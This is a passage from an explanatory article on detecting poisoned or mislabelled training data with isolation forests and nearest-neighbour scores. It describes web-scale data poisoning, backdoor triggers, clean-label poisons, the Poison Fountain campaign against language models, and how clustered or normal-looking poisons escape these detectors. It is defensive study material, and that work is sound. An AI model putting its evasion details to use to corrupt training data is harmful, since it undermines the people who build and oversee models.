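# Isolation forests and nearest-neighbour scores for finding poisoned or mislabelled training data

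## What it means to screen training data by anomaly score

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from a training set, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, photographs labelled with what they show, or pages of text. Some of those examples are usually bad, and a large training set has too many examples for anyone to read through. Anomaly detection, a branch of data mining, is one way to decide which to look at first. A program gives every example an anomaly score, a number used to rank examples by how unlike the rest they are, and people then review or delete the examples at the top of the ranking.

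Much of this screening uses two old detectors. An isolation forest scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the other points. The k-th neighbour distance scores a point by how far it is from its k-th nearest neighbour, where the user picks k, such as 5. Both work without anyone marking the bad examples in advance.

### How bad examples get in

A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserted or altered to change what the trained model does. The obvious way to get one into a training set is through the open web, from which developers of large models scrape billions of examples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that nobody can check each example by hand at that scale. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Whoever trains the model downloads the pictures later, sometimes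 years after the makers of the list looked at them, and by then a different picture may be at the same address. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a person with a modest budget could have gained control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten such datasets.

One example is Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026. It asks website owners to hide links on their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect the material they lead to. Landymore reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) that this material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, intended to damage the language models that train on it.

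Poisoned or mislabelled data can also come from outside contributors. A spam filter that learns from its users' feedback also learns from any spammers among those users. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, give this example and add that malware researchers often collect their samples from public upload services, where wrong labels are common.

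Some poisoned examples make a model perform worse. Others plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on a photograph. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the test inputs lack the trigger. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that poisoning 0.01% of the training set can plant a backdoor in models that learn from image–caption pairs, compared with 1% to 10% for classifiers that learn from labelled examples.

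A mislabelled example is a training example whose label is wrong, by accident or on purpose. ImageNet, the photograph collection that has been the standard test of image recognition since 2012, contains a picture of a suspension bridge labelled "pier". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the collection's validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. They attribute much of the error to minimally trained crowd workers, and note that an image's label typically comes from the search query that fetched it, even if the picture shows something else.

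The poisoned and mislabelled categories overlap, since a person can poison a dataset by changing its labels. But a poisoned example doesn't need a wrong label. A clean-label poison has a label that looks right to a human reader. For example, it could be a photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", with an alteration that the reader doesn't notice or doesn't mind.

### From example to flag

Screening a training example, such as a photograph, usually starts with running it through a neural network to get an embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents an image or text. Embeddings are more useful to compare than raw photographs, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. If the network works well, two pictures of dogs have embeddings that lie close together, and a picture of an invoice has one that lies far from both.

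The detector then gives each embedding an anomaly score and ranks the examples by score. Next, somebody chooses a cut-off, t. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the detector flags example i if its score sᵢ > t. A user might set t from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, or might simply remove a fixed percentage of the examples, starting with the highest scores. Either way, Huang and colleagues regard the ranking as crucial. If the poisoned examples do not rank above the clean ones, no choice of t will separate them.

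Flagged examples can be removed automatically or reviewed by people, depending on the budget. Automatic removal takes almost no effort per example but discards some good data. Human review keeps the good data but takes time, and a filter helps mainly by shortening the list of examples to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an automatic filter before human review and found that this often cut the number of examples to check by as much as 90%.

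Making a detector "more sensitive" can mean changing its settings or lowering its cut-off. The settings affect the score itself. They include k, for the neighbour distance, and the subsample size ψ, the number of points drawn to build each tree of an isolation forest. Changing k from 5 to 50, for example, changes the order in which examples rank. Lowering the cut-off flags more examples without changing their order, so a poisoned example that ranked below 900 good ones still ranks below them.

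Paudice and colleagues trained a spam filter on 200 emails and added poisoned examples equal to 20% of that number, which raised its error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. They then scored each training example by its distance to its fifth nearest neighbour and, without changing the score, tried three cut-offs, set to keep 90%, 95% or 99% of genuine emails. Screening reduced the error rate to 11.7% with the 90% cut-off and 11.4% with the other two.

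The cut-off hardly mattered because the ranking was so good. The poisons in that experiment were designed to do as much damage as possible, without any attempt to hide them, and they lay far from any real email. The team also measured distances to a separate set of 200 emails known to be clean. Someone with a freshly scraped corpus rarely has such a set and must look for each point's neighbours among data that may itself contain poison.

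Government security agencies recommend this kind of screening. In *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), a joint information sheet published in May, six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise running anomaly detection before training and removing malicious or suspicious points. They do not name a detector. They write that filtering at web scale is still a research problem, so prescribing precise methods is impractical for now and the work is "a best-effort endeavor". In October, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries. They also recommend filtering to reduce outliers and poisoned content, but warn that prevention often works better than detection for data.

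### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented training set of 1,020 examples, of which 20 are bad, and a detector whose scores fall into three bands.

| Anomaly score | Bad examples | Good examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 45 |
| Middle | 3 | 155 |
| Low | 2 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 |

If the cut-off sits just below the high band, the detector flags 60 examples. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. Recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of good examples that the detector flags, here 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%.

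Lowering the cut-off to also include the middle band makes the detector flag 218 examples. Recall rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, while precision drops to about 8%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", describes the ranking and ignores the cut-off. It is the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. As Google's machine-learning course explains, this chance does not depend on where anyone sets the threshold, and a value of 0.5 is what coin flips would give. The table yields it by counting pairs. There are 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 ways to pick one bad and one good example. The bad one falls in a higher band in 15 × 955 + 3 × 800 = 16,725 of them. In another 15 × 45 + 3 × 155 + 2 × 800 = 2,740 pairs the two share a band, and by convention a tie counts as half. So

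AUC = (16,725 + 1,370) / 20,000 ≈ 0.90.

Even with an AUC of 0.90, three out of every four examples flagged at the stricter cut-off were good. Good examples outnumber bad ones by 50 to 1 here, so a low false-alarm rate still flags many good examples, and the problem is worse when poisoned examples are rarer.

The recall a filter needs depends on what the bad examples do. Carlini and colleagues note that large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, while a tiny amount of deliberate poison can teach them a specific mistake. Removing 90% of the accidental errors probably achieves most of what users want from a filter, but removing 90% of the poison may achieve little if the remaining tenth is enough to plant a backdoor.

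### Why nobody can fill in the table

All four numbers depend on sorting examples into "bad" and "good" columns, and a real corpus doesn't come with that split. Huang and colleagues assume a defender who does not know the share of poisoned examples, the trigger, the behaviour the attacker wants, or whether any given pair is clean. A defender who knew which pairs were poisoned could simply delete them. Researchers can publish AUC figures because they planted the poison themselves, and those figures may not carry over to poison planted by someone else.

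For wrong labels, people can fill in part of the table by hand. Northcutt and colleagues flagged likely errors in ten well-known datasets, using a classifier's predicted probabilities instead of an anomaly score. They then showed flagged examples to crowd workers, five per example. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share ranged from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for AudioSet, a set of sound clips.

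Checking the examples a filter flagged gives its precision, but recall is much harder to measure because the errors it missed are somewhere among the unflagged examples. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images and confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the set. They treated their error estimates as a lower bound. Five years later, Volkov and colleagues found an error rate of 12%, which implies around 6,000 errors, so the earlier list caught no more than about half. This figure is rough because the two teams defined an error somewhat differently. Discovering the shortfall required re-examining the whole validation set.

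Even precision may be impossible to measure for poisoned examples, because a reviewer who looks at a clean-label poison sees a correct label. The NSA and its partners similarly say that some edits to web pages appear valid to human reviewers but still affect what a model learns.

### Few and different

Without labels, the user of a detector has to assume that anomalies are "few and different", as *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) describes them. The isolation forest depends on this assumption because random splits separate a lone, distant point sooner than a point inside a cluster. The k-th neighbour distance depends on it too, since a point gets a high score only if fewer than k others lie close by. Poisoned or mislabelled examples can violate the assumption if they are numerous, similar to one another, or similar to normal data.

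Bad examples can make up a large share of a dataset. ImageNet-Hard is a test set built from images that models got wrong. A model can be marked wrong because the image is difficult or because the label itself is false, so selecting for failure also selects for bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in that set are wrong. Part of the estimate rests on a single volunteer's judgement, but even a much lower figure would be too high for a method that treats bad examples as rare. The agencies attach a similar condition to another of their remedies, diluting poison with additional clean data, which works only if there are few poisoned examples.

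Poisoned or mislabelled examples can resemble one another. Paudice and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for assuming that outliers arise independently, when a capable attacker generates the poisoned examples together. Examples made for the same purpose may also share a trigger or a caption, and their embeddings can end up side by side. Each one then has near neighbours that keep its anomaly score low. Accidental errors also follow patterns. Northcutt and colleagues found that the label noise in their datasets was mostly systematic; a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

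Poisoned or mislabelled examples can also look normal. Paudice and colleagues also tested label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the label of a genuine example. Flipped labels did less damage than the purpose-built poisons when no filter was in place, but they were much harder to detect. The photograph of the suspension bridge labelled "pier" is also hard to detect. The image itself is ordinary, so a detector that uses only the image embedding has no anomaly to find. The photograph may stand out, but only when compared with other pictures labelled "pier".

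Good examples can also look strange. The false alarms that Northcutt and colleagues collected included a photograph showing only part of a sewing machine, and one of an aeroplane taken from the pilot's seat, with a runway ahead and a bit of the nose in view. Both labels were correct. Pictures like these are rare and unlike the rest of their class, so a filter that deletes the most anomalous examples first is likely to delete them early.

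## How an isolation forest scores a point

Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed the isolation forest in *Isolation Forest* (2008). Most detectors at the time built a profile of normal data and then looked for points that did not fit it. An isolation forest separates the points from one another without building a profile.

### Growing a tree

The detector works on a table of numbers, with one row per training example and one column per feature. If the examples are embeddings, each feature is one of the numbers in the embedding. To build a tree, the program follows these steps:

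1. Draw ψ examples at random from the training set.
2. Pick a feature at random.
3. Pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature among the examples in hand.
4. Send the examples below the split value down the left branch and the others down the right branch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each branch until it holds a single example or reaches a depth limit.

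The program then draws a new sample and builds another tree, repeating this until it has, typically, 100 trees. To score an example, it runs the example down every tree and counts the splits it passes through in each, which is its depth, h. The average depth over all the trees is E[h], and a low average marks an unusual example.

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, restate the original formula for turning average depth into an anomaly score:

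s = 2^(−E[h]/c(ψ)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

H(i) is the harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i. c(n) comes from the theory of binary search trees, which store sorted values. It is the average depth of a search for a value that isn't in the tree. If n points sit at equal intervals along a line, c(n) is also exactly their average depth in an isolation tree.

Dividing by c(ψ) makes depths comparable between samples of different sizes. A depth of 6 is shallow in a tree built from 256 points, where c is about 10.2, but deep in a tree built from 11, where c is about 4.0. A point of average depth scores 2^(−1) = 0.5. Scores approach 1 for points that are isolated after very few splits and 0 for points that take very many. Ranking examples by score gives the same order as ranking them by depth, shallowest first.

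### Eleven points on a line

Suppose the clean examples are the integers 0 to 9 and the one outlier is 30. Every tree uses all eleven points and has no depth limit.

The first split value falls between 0 and 30. The gap from 9 to 30 covers 21 of those 30 units, so the first split has a 70% chance of isolating the outlier. If the split falls at 3.4 instead, the outlier is still in a branch with the points 4 to 9. The next split then falls between 4 and 30 and isolates the outlier with probability 21/26, or about 81%. The point 5 has neighbours on both sides, so it always needs at least two splits and usually needs several more.

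Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, found an exact formula for the expected depth when there is only one feature. For points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ,

E[h(xᵢ)] = Σⱼ₌₂…ᵢ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁…ₙ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Each gap between adjacent points contributes one term, which is the length of the gap divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far end. For the outlier, the gap from 9 to 30 contributes 21/21 = 1, the gap from 8 to 9 contributes 1/22, and so on down to 1/30 for the gap from 0 to 1, for a total of 1.35. For the point 0, the nine small gaps contribute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9 = 2.83 and the large one contributes 21/30 = 0.70. For the point 5, the gaps on the left contribute 2.283, the small gaps on the right 2.083, and the large gap 21/25 = 0.84.

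| Point | Expected depth | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 3.53 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.83 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.21 | 0.41 |

Each term in the formula is the probability that a split inside a particular gap adds to the depth of xᵢ. It does so only if the gap and xᵢ are still in the same branch. An earlier split between them would have separated them, but splits elsewhere make no difference. The gap therefore adds to the depth if the first split in the stretch from its far end to xᵢ falls inside the gap. Split values are uniformly random, so the probability is the length of the gap divided by the length of the stretch. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of splits.

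Zheng and colleagues derive the formula by treating tree growth as a random walk whose state is the pair of points at the ends of the branch containing xᵢ. For the point 5, the walk starts at (0, 30). Each split moves one end inwards and is more likely to fall in a longer gap. The walk stops when both ends have reached 5. Moves of the left end don't affect how many moves the right end makes on average, so the formula counts each end's moves in a separate sum.

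With two or more features, there may be no such formula. Zheng and colleagues give an example with four points and two features, where one point has an expected depth of 491/288. Averaging that point's expected depths on each feature alone gives 492/288. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the one-feature formula can't be extended by averaging over features. Embeddings have hundreds of features, so the one-dimensional arithmetic is a guide to how a forest behaves on them but doesn't predict its scores.

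### What the settings do

According to *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021), the 2008 paper suggested using 100 trees, each built from 256 points, and this is the usual starting point. *IsolationForest* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has the same defaults.

Using more trees makes the ranking less noisy. In the eleven-point example, the depth of the point 5 varies between trees with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so its average over 100 trees is typically off by about 0.13. That error is far too small to confuse the outlier with the point 0. But the points 4 and 5 have expected depths of 5.17 and 5.21, so 100 trees will often put them in the wrong order. Using four times as many trees halves the error.

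Zheng and colleagues also give a formal bound on this error, but it is too loose to help choose the number of trees. For 100 trees and 256 points, it doesn't rule out an error of a whole split. Their simulations are more informative. They built forests of 100 to 1,000 trees on random data and on single features of real datasets, and the measured depths quickly approached the formula's values as they added trees.

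The subsample size ψ also limits how many examples are used to build the trees. With ψ = 256, 100 trees contain at most 25,600 examples, so in a dataset of a million, more than 97% of the examples are scored only by trees that do not contain them.

Zheng and colleagues worked out what this does in one dimension. A point missing from a tree's sample that falls between two sampled points gets a depth between theirs, weighted by how close it is to each. A missing point beyond the end of the sample gets the same depth as the last sampled point. If a tree contains only the clean points 0 to 9, an outlier at 30 or 300 gets a depth of 2.83, the same as the clean points at either end, so its anomaly score is no higher than theirs.

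A larger subsample size ψ puts a given outlier into more of the trees but requires more computing. It also puts more members of a group of similar outliers into the same tree, where they can make one another harder to isolate.

The depth limit depends on ψ, and in scikit-learn it is log₂ ψ rounded up, which is 8 for 256 points. If m examples are still together when a branch reaches the limit, the program adds c(m) to their depth, an estimate of how many more splits they would have needed. The limit saves time but blurs differences among ordinary points, which matter little to someone who reads the ranking from the top. Zheng and colleagues leave the limit out of their analysis because, they say, it doesn't change the order of the depths.

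By default, every tree can split on any feature, but a user can restrict each tree to a random subset of the features. A poisoned example that is unusual on only one feature will then appear ordinary in every tree that lacks that feature. Even when all the features are available, a forest with hundreds of them will seldom split on the one that matters.

The random seed determines all the forest's random choices. Without a fixed seed, two runs on the same data produce somewhat different rankings. Running the forest with several seeds is a quick way to check whether an example is near the cut-off by chance.

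Scikit-learn's contamination setting only moves the cut-off for flagging points. Setting it to 0.1 flags the top tenth of the ranking. By default, the setting is automatic and the cut-off is a score of 0.5. In the table above, that cut-off flags the outlier and two clean points, 0 and 9. Until version 0.22 the default was 0.1, so the same code can flag different numbers of examples under old and new versions.

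According to R-universe's *Package 'isotree'*, the package's default settings match none of the published recommendations and are likely to give very different results from other software. A user who wants to imitate scikit-learn has to set the number of trees, the sample size and several other options. Reproducing a ranking therefore requires knowing which library was used and with what settings.

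### One outlier at the edge, or in a gap

The outlier at 30 was easy to isolate because every other point lay on one side of it. An outlier can also sit between two groups of clean points, such as an image whose embedding falls between those of dogs and cats. A single split cannot isolate it because it has clean points on both sides.

Zheng and colleagues calculated how far a single outlier must be from the clean points in each case. Let U be the largest gap between adjacent clean points, L the smallest, and κ = U/L. An isolation forest is certain to rank an edge outlier first if that outlier is more than U × κ from the nearest clean point. An outlier in the middle needs a gap on each side proportional to √(n₀κ), where n₀ is the number of clean points.

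Below these worst-case thresholds, the detector fails for at least one arrangement of the clean points, but it may still work on a given dataset. The analysis also assumes uneven spacing, with κ at least √(n+3) for n points in total. Zheng and colleagues checked this assumption on a large public collection of datasets, and nearly all of the 930,751 usable features satisfied it.

Evenly spaced points do not satisfy the assumption, but the depth formula still applies to them and shows the difference clearly. If the clean points are one unit apart, an outlier at the edge ranks first whenever its gap is larger than one unit, however many clean points there are. If the outlier is instead midway between two equal groups of these clean points, the smallest whole-number gap that makes it rank first is 5 for 10 clean points, 11 for 100 and 33 for 1,000.

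The square root arises because the outlier has to be shallower than the clean points at the outer ends, which are the shallowest clean points. The depth of an outer point grows roughly like ln n₀. The outlier is in the middle, so cuts have to separate it from a group on each side, and with a gap of θ its depth grows roughly like 2 ln(n₀/θ). For the outlier to be shallower, θ² has to be larger than about n₀.

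Zheng and colleagues analysed a nearest-neighbour score that averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours. For an outlier at the edge, the threshold is U + (k−1)(U−L)/2, where U and L are the largest and smallest gaps between clean points. If those gaps range from 1 to 2 units, the threshold is 4 units for k = 5 and 26.5 for k = 50, compared with 4 for the isolation forest. For an outlier in the middle, the threshold also grows with k but does not depend on the number of clean points. In the evenly spaced example with k = 20, the gap has to exceed 6 units, whether there are 100 clean points or 1,000.

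Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive to outliers in the middle but adapt better, because their thresholds depend on the data rather than on a number the user chooses. That conclusion is fair for trees built on the whole dataset, the case they analysed. In practice, the user also chooses the subsample size ψ, and subsampling can make an outlier in the middle undetectable.

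For example, suppose the clean points are at 0 to 4 and 46 to 50, with an outlier at 25. In trees that contain all eleven points, the outlier has an expected depth of 2.34, compared with 3.46 for the clean points at 0 and 50. In a tree that contains only the clean points, the outlier gets the expected depth of its neighbours at 4 and 46, which is 3.17, while the points at 0 and 50 have an expected depth of 3.08. The outlier then ranks as less anomalous than the points at 0 and 50, wherever it lies in the gap.

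### Ghost clusters and sloping splits

A further weakness appears with two or more features. Each split uses a single feature, so on a two-dimensional plot every cut is a horizontal or vertical line. Hariri and colleagues mapped the anomaly scores across the plane for a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0). The scores should depend only on distance from the centre, but bands of lower scores ran out from the cloud horizontally and vertically. This happens because the vertical lines that cut up the cloud also tend to run through the areas above and below it, and the horizontal lines through the areas to its left and right. A point near (4, 0) therefore goes through many more splits than one near (3, 3), and gets a lower score, although the two are about equally far from the centre.

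With two clusters, the bands cross. Hariri and colleagues placed one cluster at (0, 10) and another at (10, 0), and the forest also gave low scores to two empty regions near (0, 0) and (10, 10), which they call "ghost" clusters. A poisoned example in such a region has an ordinary value on each feature but an unusual combination of the two. Suppose newsletters contain many links and few figures, and invoices the reverse. An email with many of both resembles neither, yet a standard isolation forest may score it as normal.

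Hariri and colleagues propose the extended isolation forest as a remedy, which cuts at random angles. At each split, the program draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the data, and sends an example **x** to the left branch if (**x** − **p**)·**n** ≤ 0. The cut is a sloping line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The user can choose how many features each cut involves, and choosing one gives the standard forest. The formula for the score stays the same.

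The ghosts disappeared, and AUC rose from 0.869 to 0.999 on the two-cluster data and from 0.809 to 0.924 on points scattered around a sine wave. These tests were easier than a poisoned training set would be, because Hariri and colleagues built the trees from 2,000 clean points and added the 200 anomalies afterwards.

The gains on real data were smaller. AUC rose by 0.003 on a mammography dataset, 0.027 on a heart-monitoring one, and about 0.06 on two others. The paper reports a much larger gain on a fifth dataset, on forest cover, but all four figures in that row match those for the sine wave, so one of the rows is probably a copying mistake. Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time.

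Hariri and colleagues expect the standard forest to do better than one with sloping cuts when the data vary widely on one feature and hardly at all on the others. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes a compromise in which the user makes some cut directions more likely than others. When the cuts run mostly parallel to one axis, a point with an odd value along that axis takes more splits to isolate, so the forest becomes less sensitive to that feature and more sensitive to the rest. To use this against poison, a defender would need to know in advance which features the poisoned examples disturb.

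## How nearest-neighbour distances score a point

An isolation forest never measures the distance between two points, whereas nearest-neighbour scores consist of little else.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

An early detector by Knorr and Ng flagged a point if too few others lay within a fixed distance of it. In *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim objected that this distance is hard to choose and that a yes-or-no answer gives no ranking. They instead fixed the number of neighbours, k, and scored each point q by k-dist(q), the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour, not counting q itself.

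A common variant scores a point by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, Schubert expects a score built from all k distances to be more stable than one that uses only the distance to the kth neighbour.

Here are both scores for the clean points 0 to 9 and the outlier at 30. The two scores are equal when k = 1.

| Point | k = 1, either score | k = 3, k-th neighbour distance | k = 3, mean distance |
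|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| 0 and 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 to 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

The three nearest neighbours of 30 are 9, 8 and 7, at distances of 21, 22 and 23. Point 5 has a neighbour one unit away on each side, and its third neighbour, either 3 or 7, is two units away. Points 0 and 9 score slightly higher than the other clean points because all their neighbours lie on one side.

Moving the outlier from 30 to 300 raises its k-th neighbour distance from 23 to 293. Unlike the isolation forest's score, the neighbour distance has no fixed scale. A score of 23 is high only because the other points score 2 or 3, so a cut-off that works for one network's embeddings may be useless for another's.

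### Comparing a point with its neighbours

Some parts of a dataset are more crowded than others. A shop's product photographs may all look much alike, while paintings differ widely. Suppose the photographs are at positions 0, 1, 2, … 9 on a line and the paintings are at 100, 110, 120, … 190. The one bad example is at 15, just outside the photographs.

With k = 3, the bad example scores 8, the distance to its third-nearest neighbour, while every painting scores 20 or 30. A reviewer working down the ranking would look at all ten paintings before reaching the bad example. Ranking by mean distance has the same problem.

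A local density ratio avoids this by comparing a point's neighbour distance with those of its neighbours. The simplest version is the simplified local outlier factor, SLOF:

SLOF(q) = the mean, over the k nearest neighbours o of q, of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

The bad example's neighbours are at 9, 8 and 7, and their own k-th neighbour distances are 3, 2 and 2. Its SLOF is therefore (8/3 + 8/2 + 8/2)/3 = 3.56. The painting at 100 has a k-th neighbour distance of 30, but that distance is 20 for each of its three neighbours, so its SLOF is only 1.5.

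| Point | k-th neighbour distance | SLOF | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (bad) | 8 | 3.56 | 3.04 |
| Photographs at the ends (0, 9) | 3 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Photograph in the middle (4) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Paintings at the ends (100, 190) | 30 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Painting in the middle (140) | 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last column is the original local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000). It replaces the plain distance from a point p to its neighbour o with a "reachability distance":

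reach(p, o) = the larger of d(p, o) and k-dist(o)

The reachability distance from p to o is never less than the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. The program averages the reachability distances from p to its neighbours and uses the inverse as the density around p. LOF is the average density around p's neighbours divided by the density around p. The bad example has reachability distances of 6, 7 and 8, which average 7. Its neighbours' averages are about 2.3, so its LOF is about 3.

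Taking the larger distance evens out small differences among points that are close together, so the end points score 1.07 under LOF but 1.5 under SLOF, although nothing is wrong with them. In the documentation for *Class SimplifiedLOF*, a software implementation, Schubert warns that leaving out the reachability distance makes the scores of normal points less stable. However, SLOF is simpler to calculate because it doesn't need the neighbours of a neighbour's neighbours.

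Neither ratio shows whether a sparse group is legitimate. If the ten points from 100 to 190 were poisoned examples, the k-th neighbour distance would rank them all at the top, but SLOF and LOF would give them the same scores as the photographs.

### Allowing for dimension

Density is the number of points divided by volume, and how fast volume grows with distance depends on the dimension. If the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour is twice the same distance for its neighbours, the density around it is half theirs on a line, a quarter on a flat surface and an eighth in three-dimensional space. SLOF uses the ratio of distances without adjusting for dimension, which gives the correct ratio of densities only in one dimension.

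The relevant dimension is not the length of the embedding. A network may represent each image by 1,024 numbers, yet the images of one subject may vary in only a few independent ways. Local intrinsic dimension measures this by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If a ball of radius r₁ around a point contains N₁ others and a larger ball of radius r₂ contains N₂, the dimension is roughly

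ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

If doubling the radius around a point captures four times as many points, the dimension is 2. The exact definition takes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but a finite dataset has no such limit, so programs estimate the dimension from neighbour distances. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate is the reciprocal of the average of ln(r_k/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour.

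Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, use this estimate to correct SLOF. Their score, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimension at the neighbour, LID(o):

DAO(q) = the mean, over the k nearest neighbours o of q, of (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^LID(o)

The exponent in DAO can reverse the ranking that SLOF gives two points. Suppose one point has ratios of 1.5 in a region of dimension 2, and another has ratios of 1.2 in a region of dimension 10. SLOF ranks the first higher, at 1.5 against 1.2. DAO ranks the second higher, at 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 against 1.5² = 2.25, because in ten dimensions a nearest-neighbour distance 20% longer means about a sixfold drop in density.

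Anderberg and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two clusters, one of dimension 8 and the other of dimension 2 to 32. When both had dimension 8, DAO, SLOF, LOF and the k-th neighbour distance did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, the other three fell behind DAO. The k-th neighbour distance declined most, losing almost 0.01 of AUC for each dimension of difference, because it tended to flag points from the higher-dimensional cluster.

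DAO also had the best average rank on 393 real datasets. In these comparisons, each method used whichever k from 5 to 100 gave it the highest AUC, a choice that requires knowing which points are outliers. DAO's advantage also depends on estimating the dimension well. It did worse than SLOF and LOF on the artificial data when it used an estimator based on a neural network.

### What k does

With a small k, the score depends only on a point's immediate surroundings. Suppose we add a second outlier, at 31, to the eleven points on the line. With k = 1, the score of the point at 30 drops from 21 to 1, the same as every clean point's score. With k = 3, it drops only from 23 to 22. The mean distance to the three nearest neighbours falls further, from 22 to 14.7, because the one close neighbour pulls down the average.

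Small values of k also make the scores noisy. Breunig and colleagues found that for k below 10, some points had a LOF well above 1 even in uniformly scattered data, which contain no outliers.

A large k can make small normal groups look anomalous. Suppose the clean data are the points 0 to 9, plus four points at 40, 41, 42 and 43 from a rare but legitimate subject. With k = 3, these four score 2 or 3, like the other points. With k = 4, the fourth neighbour of each is in the main group, so their scores rise to between 31 and 34.

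Breunig and colleagues show a similar effect for LOF in a dataset with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Scores in the largest group stayed near 1 for every k from 10 to 50. The group of 10 stood out strongly for k between 10 and 35, and the group of 35 began to stand out only at k = 45. From k = 36, points in the group of 35 had neighbours in the group of 10, so the two groups behaved like one group of 45. From k = 45, points in the group of 35 also had neighbours in the group of 500 and looked sparse by comparison.

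Breunig and colleagues recommend computing the local outlier factor (LOF) over a range of neighbourhood sizes k and ranking each point by its highest value. They suggest starting the range at 10 to 20 and ending it at the size of the largest group the user would want to treat as outliers. Someone looking for poisoned data has to guess that size.

Published tests disagree on how much k, the number of neighbours, matters. *COMET* (2026) and *PaAno* (2026) both score new time-series data, such as sensor readings, by distance to stored examples. In *COMET*, the best k ranged from 3 to 20 depending on the dataset, and k = 1 gave the worst results on four of five datasets by the main measure. In *PaAno*, changing k from 1 to 10 moved AUC by less than 0.01. On poisoned image–caption data, Huang and colleagues found the k-th neighbour distance, SLOF and DAO all fairly stable for k from 16 to 256.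 A likely reason is that k matters only if the data contain groups whose size falls within the range of k tested.

Zheng and colleagues say that users set an isolation forest's parameters to balance accuracy against computing time, whereas choosing k balances false alarms against misses.

### Distance, scaling and duplicates

The choice of distance measure can change which points are nearest neighbours. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. If the only candidates for the nearest neighbour of (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (10, 10), the nearest is (1, 0) under Euclidean distance but (10, 10) under cosine distance, because (10, 10) points in the same direction as (1, 1). A score based on cosine distance therefore can't detect a poisoned example whose embedding is unusual only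 in its length.

Many pipelines first rescale every embedding to length 1. Cosine distance then equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so both give the same neighbours and the same ranking by k-th neighbour distance. They can still give different SLOF rankings, because switching to cosine distance squares every ratio of distances. DAO rankings stay the same, because squaring the distances also halves the estimated dimension.

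If one feature of an email is its length in characters and another is its number of links, length will determine almost every distance. Schubert's thesis recommends first rescaling features that have different units, for example to the same range or the same variance. If they are rescaled to the same range, however, a single email with 2,000 links would squeeze the normal values, say 0 to 20, into a hundredth of that range. A standard isolation forest doesn't need rescaling, because stretching a feature also stretches the range from which the forest draws its splits.

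Duplicates are common in scraped data and distort all these scores. An example with at least k exact copies has a k-th neighbour distance of zero, so it gets the most normal score possible, even if the copies are poison. A clean point next to the copies gets an infinite SLOF score because the calculation divides by zero.

Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions, which fixes both problems for exact copies. This doesn't help with near-copies, such as a photograph saved at two sizes, because the distance between them is tiny but not zero. Anderberg and colleagues removed all duplicate records before testing, so their results don't show how duplicates affect the scores.

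### Where to look for neighbours

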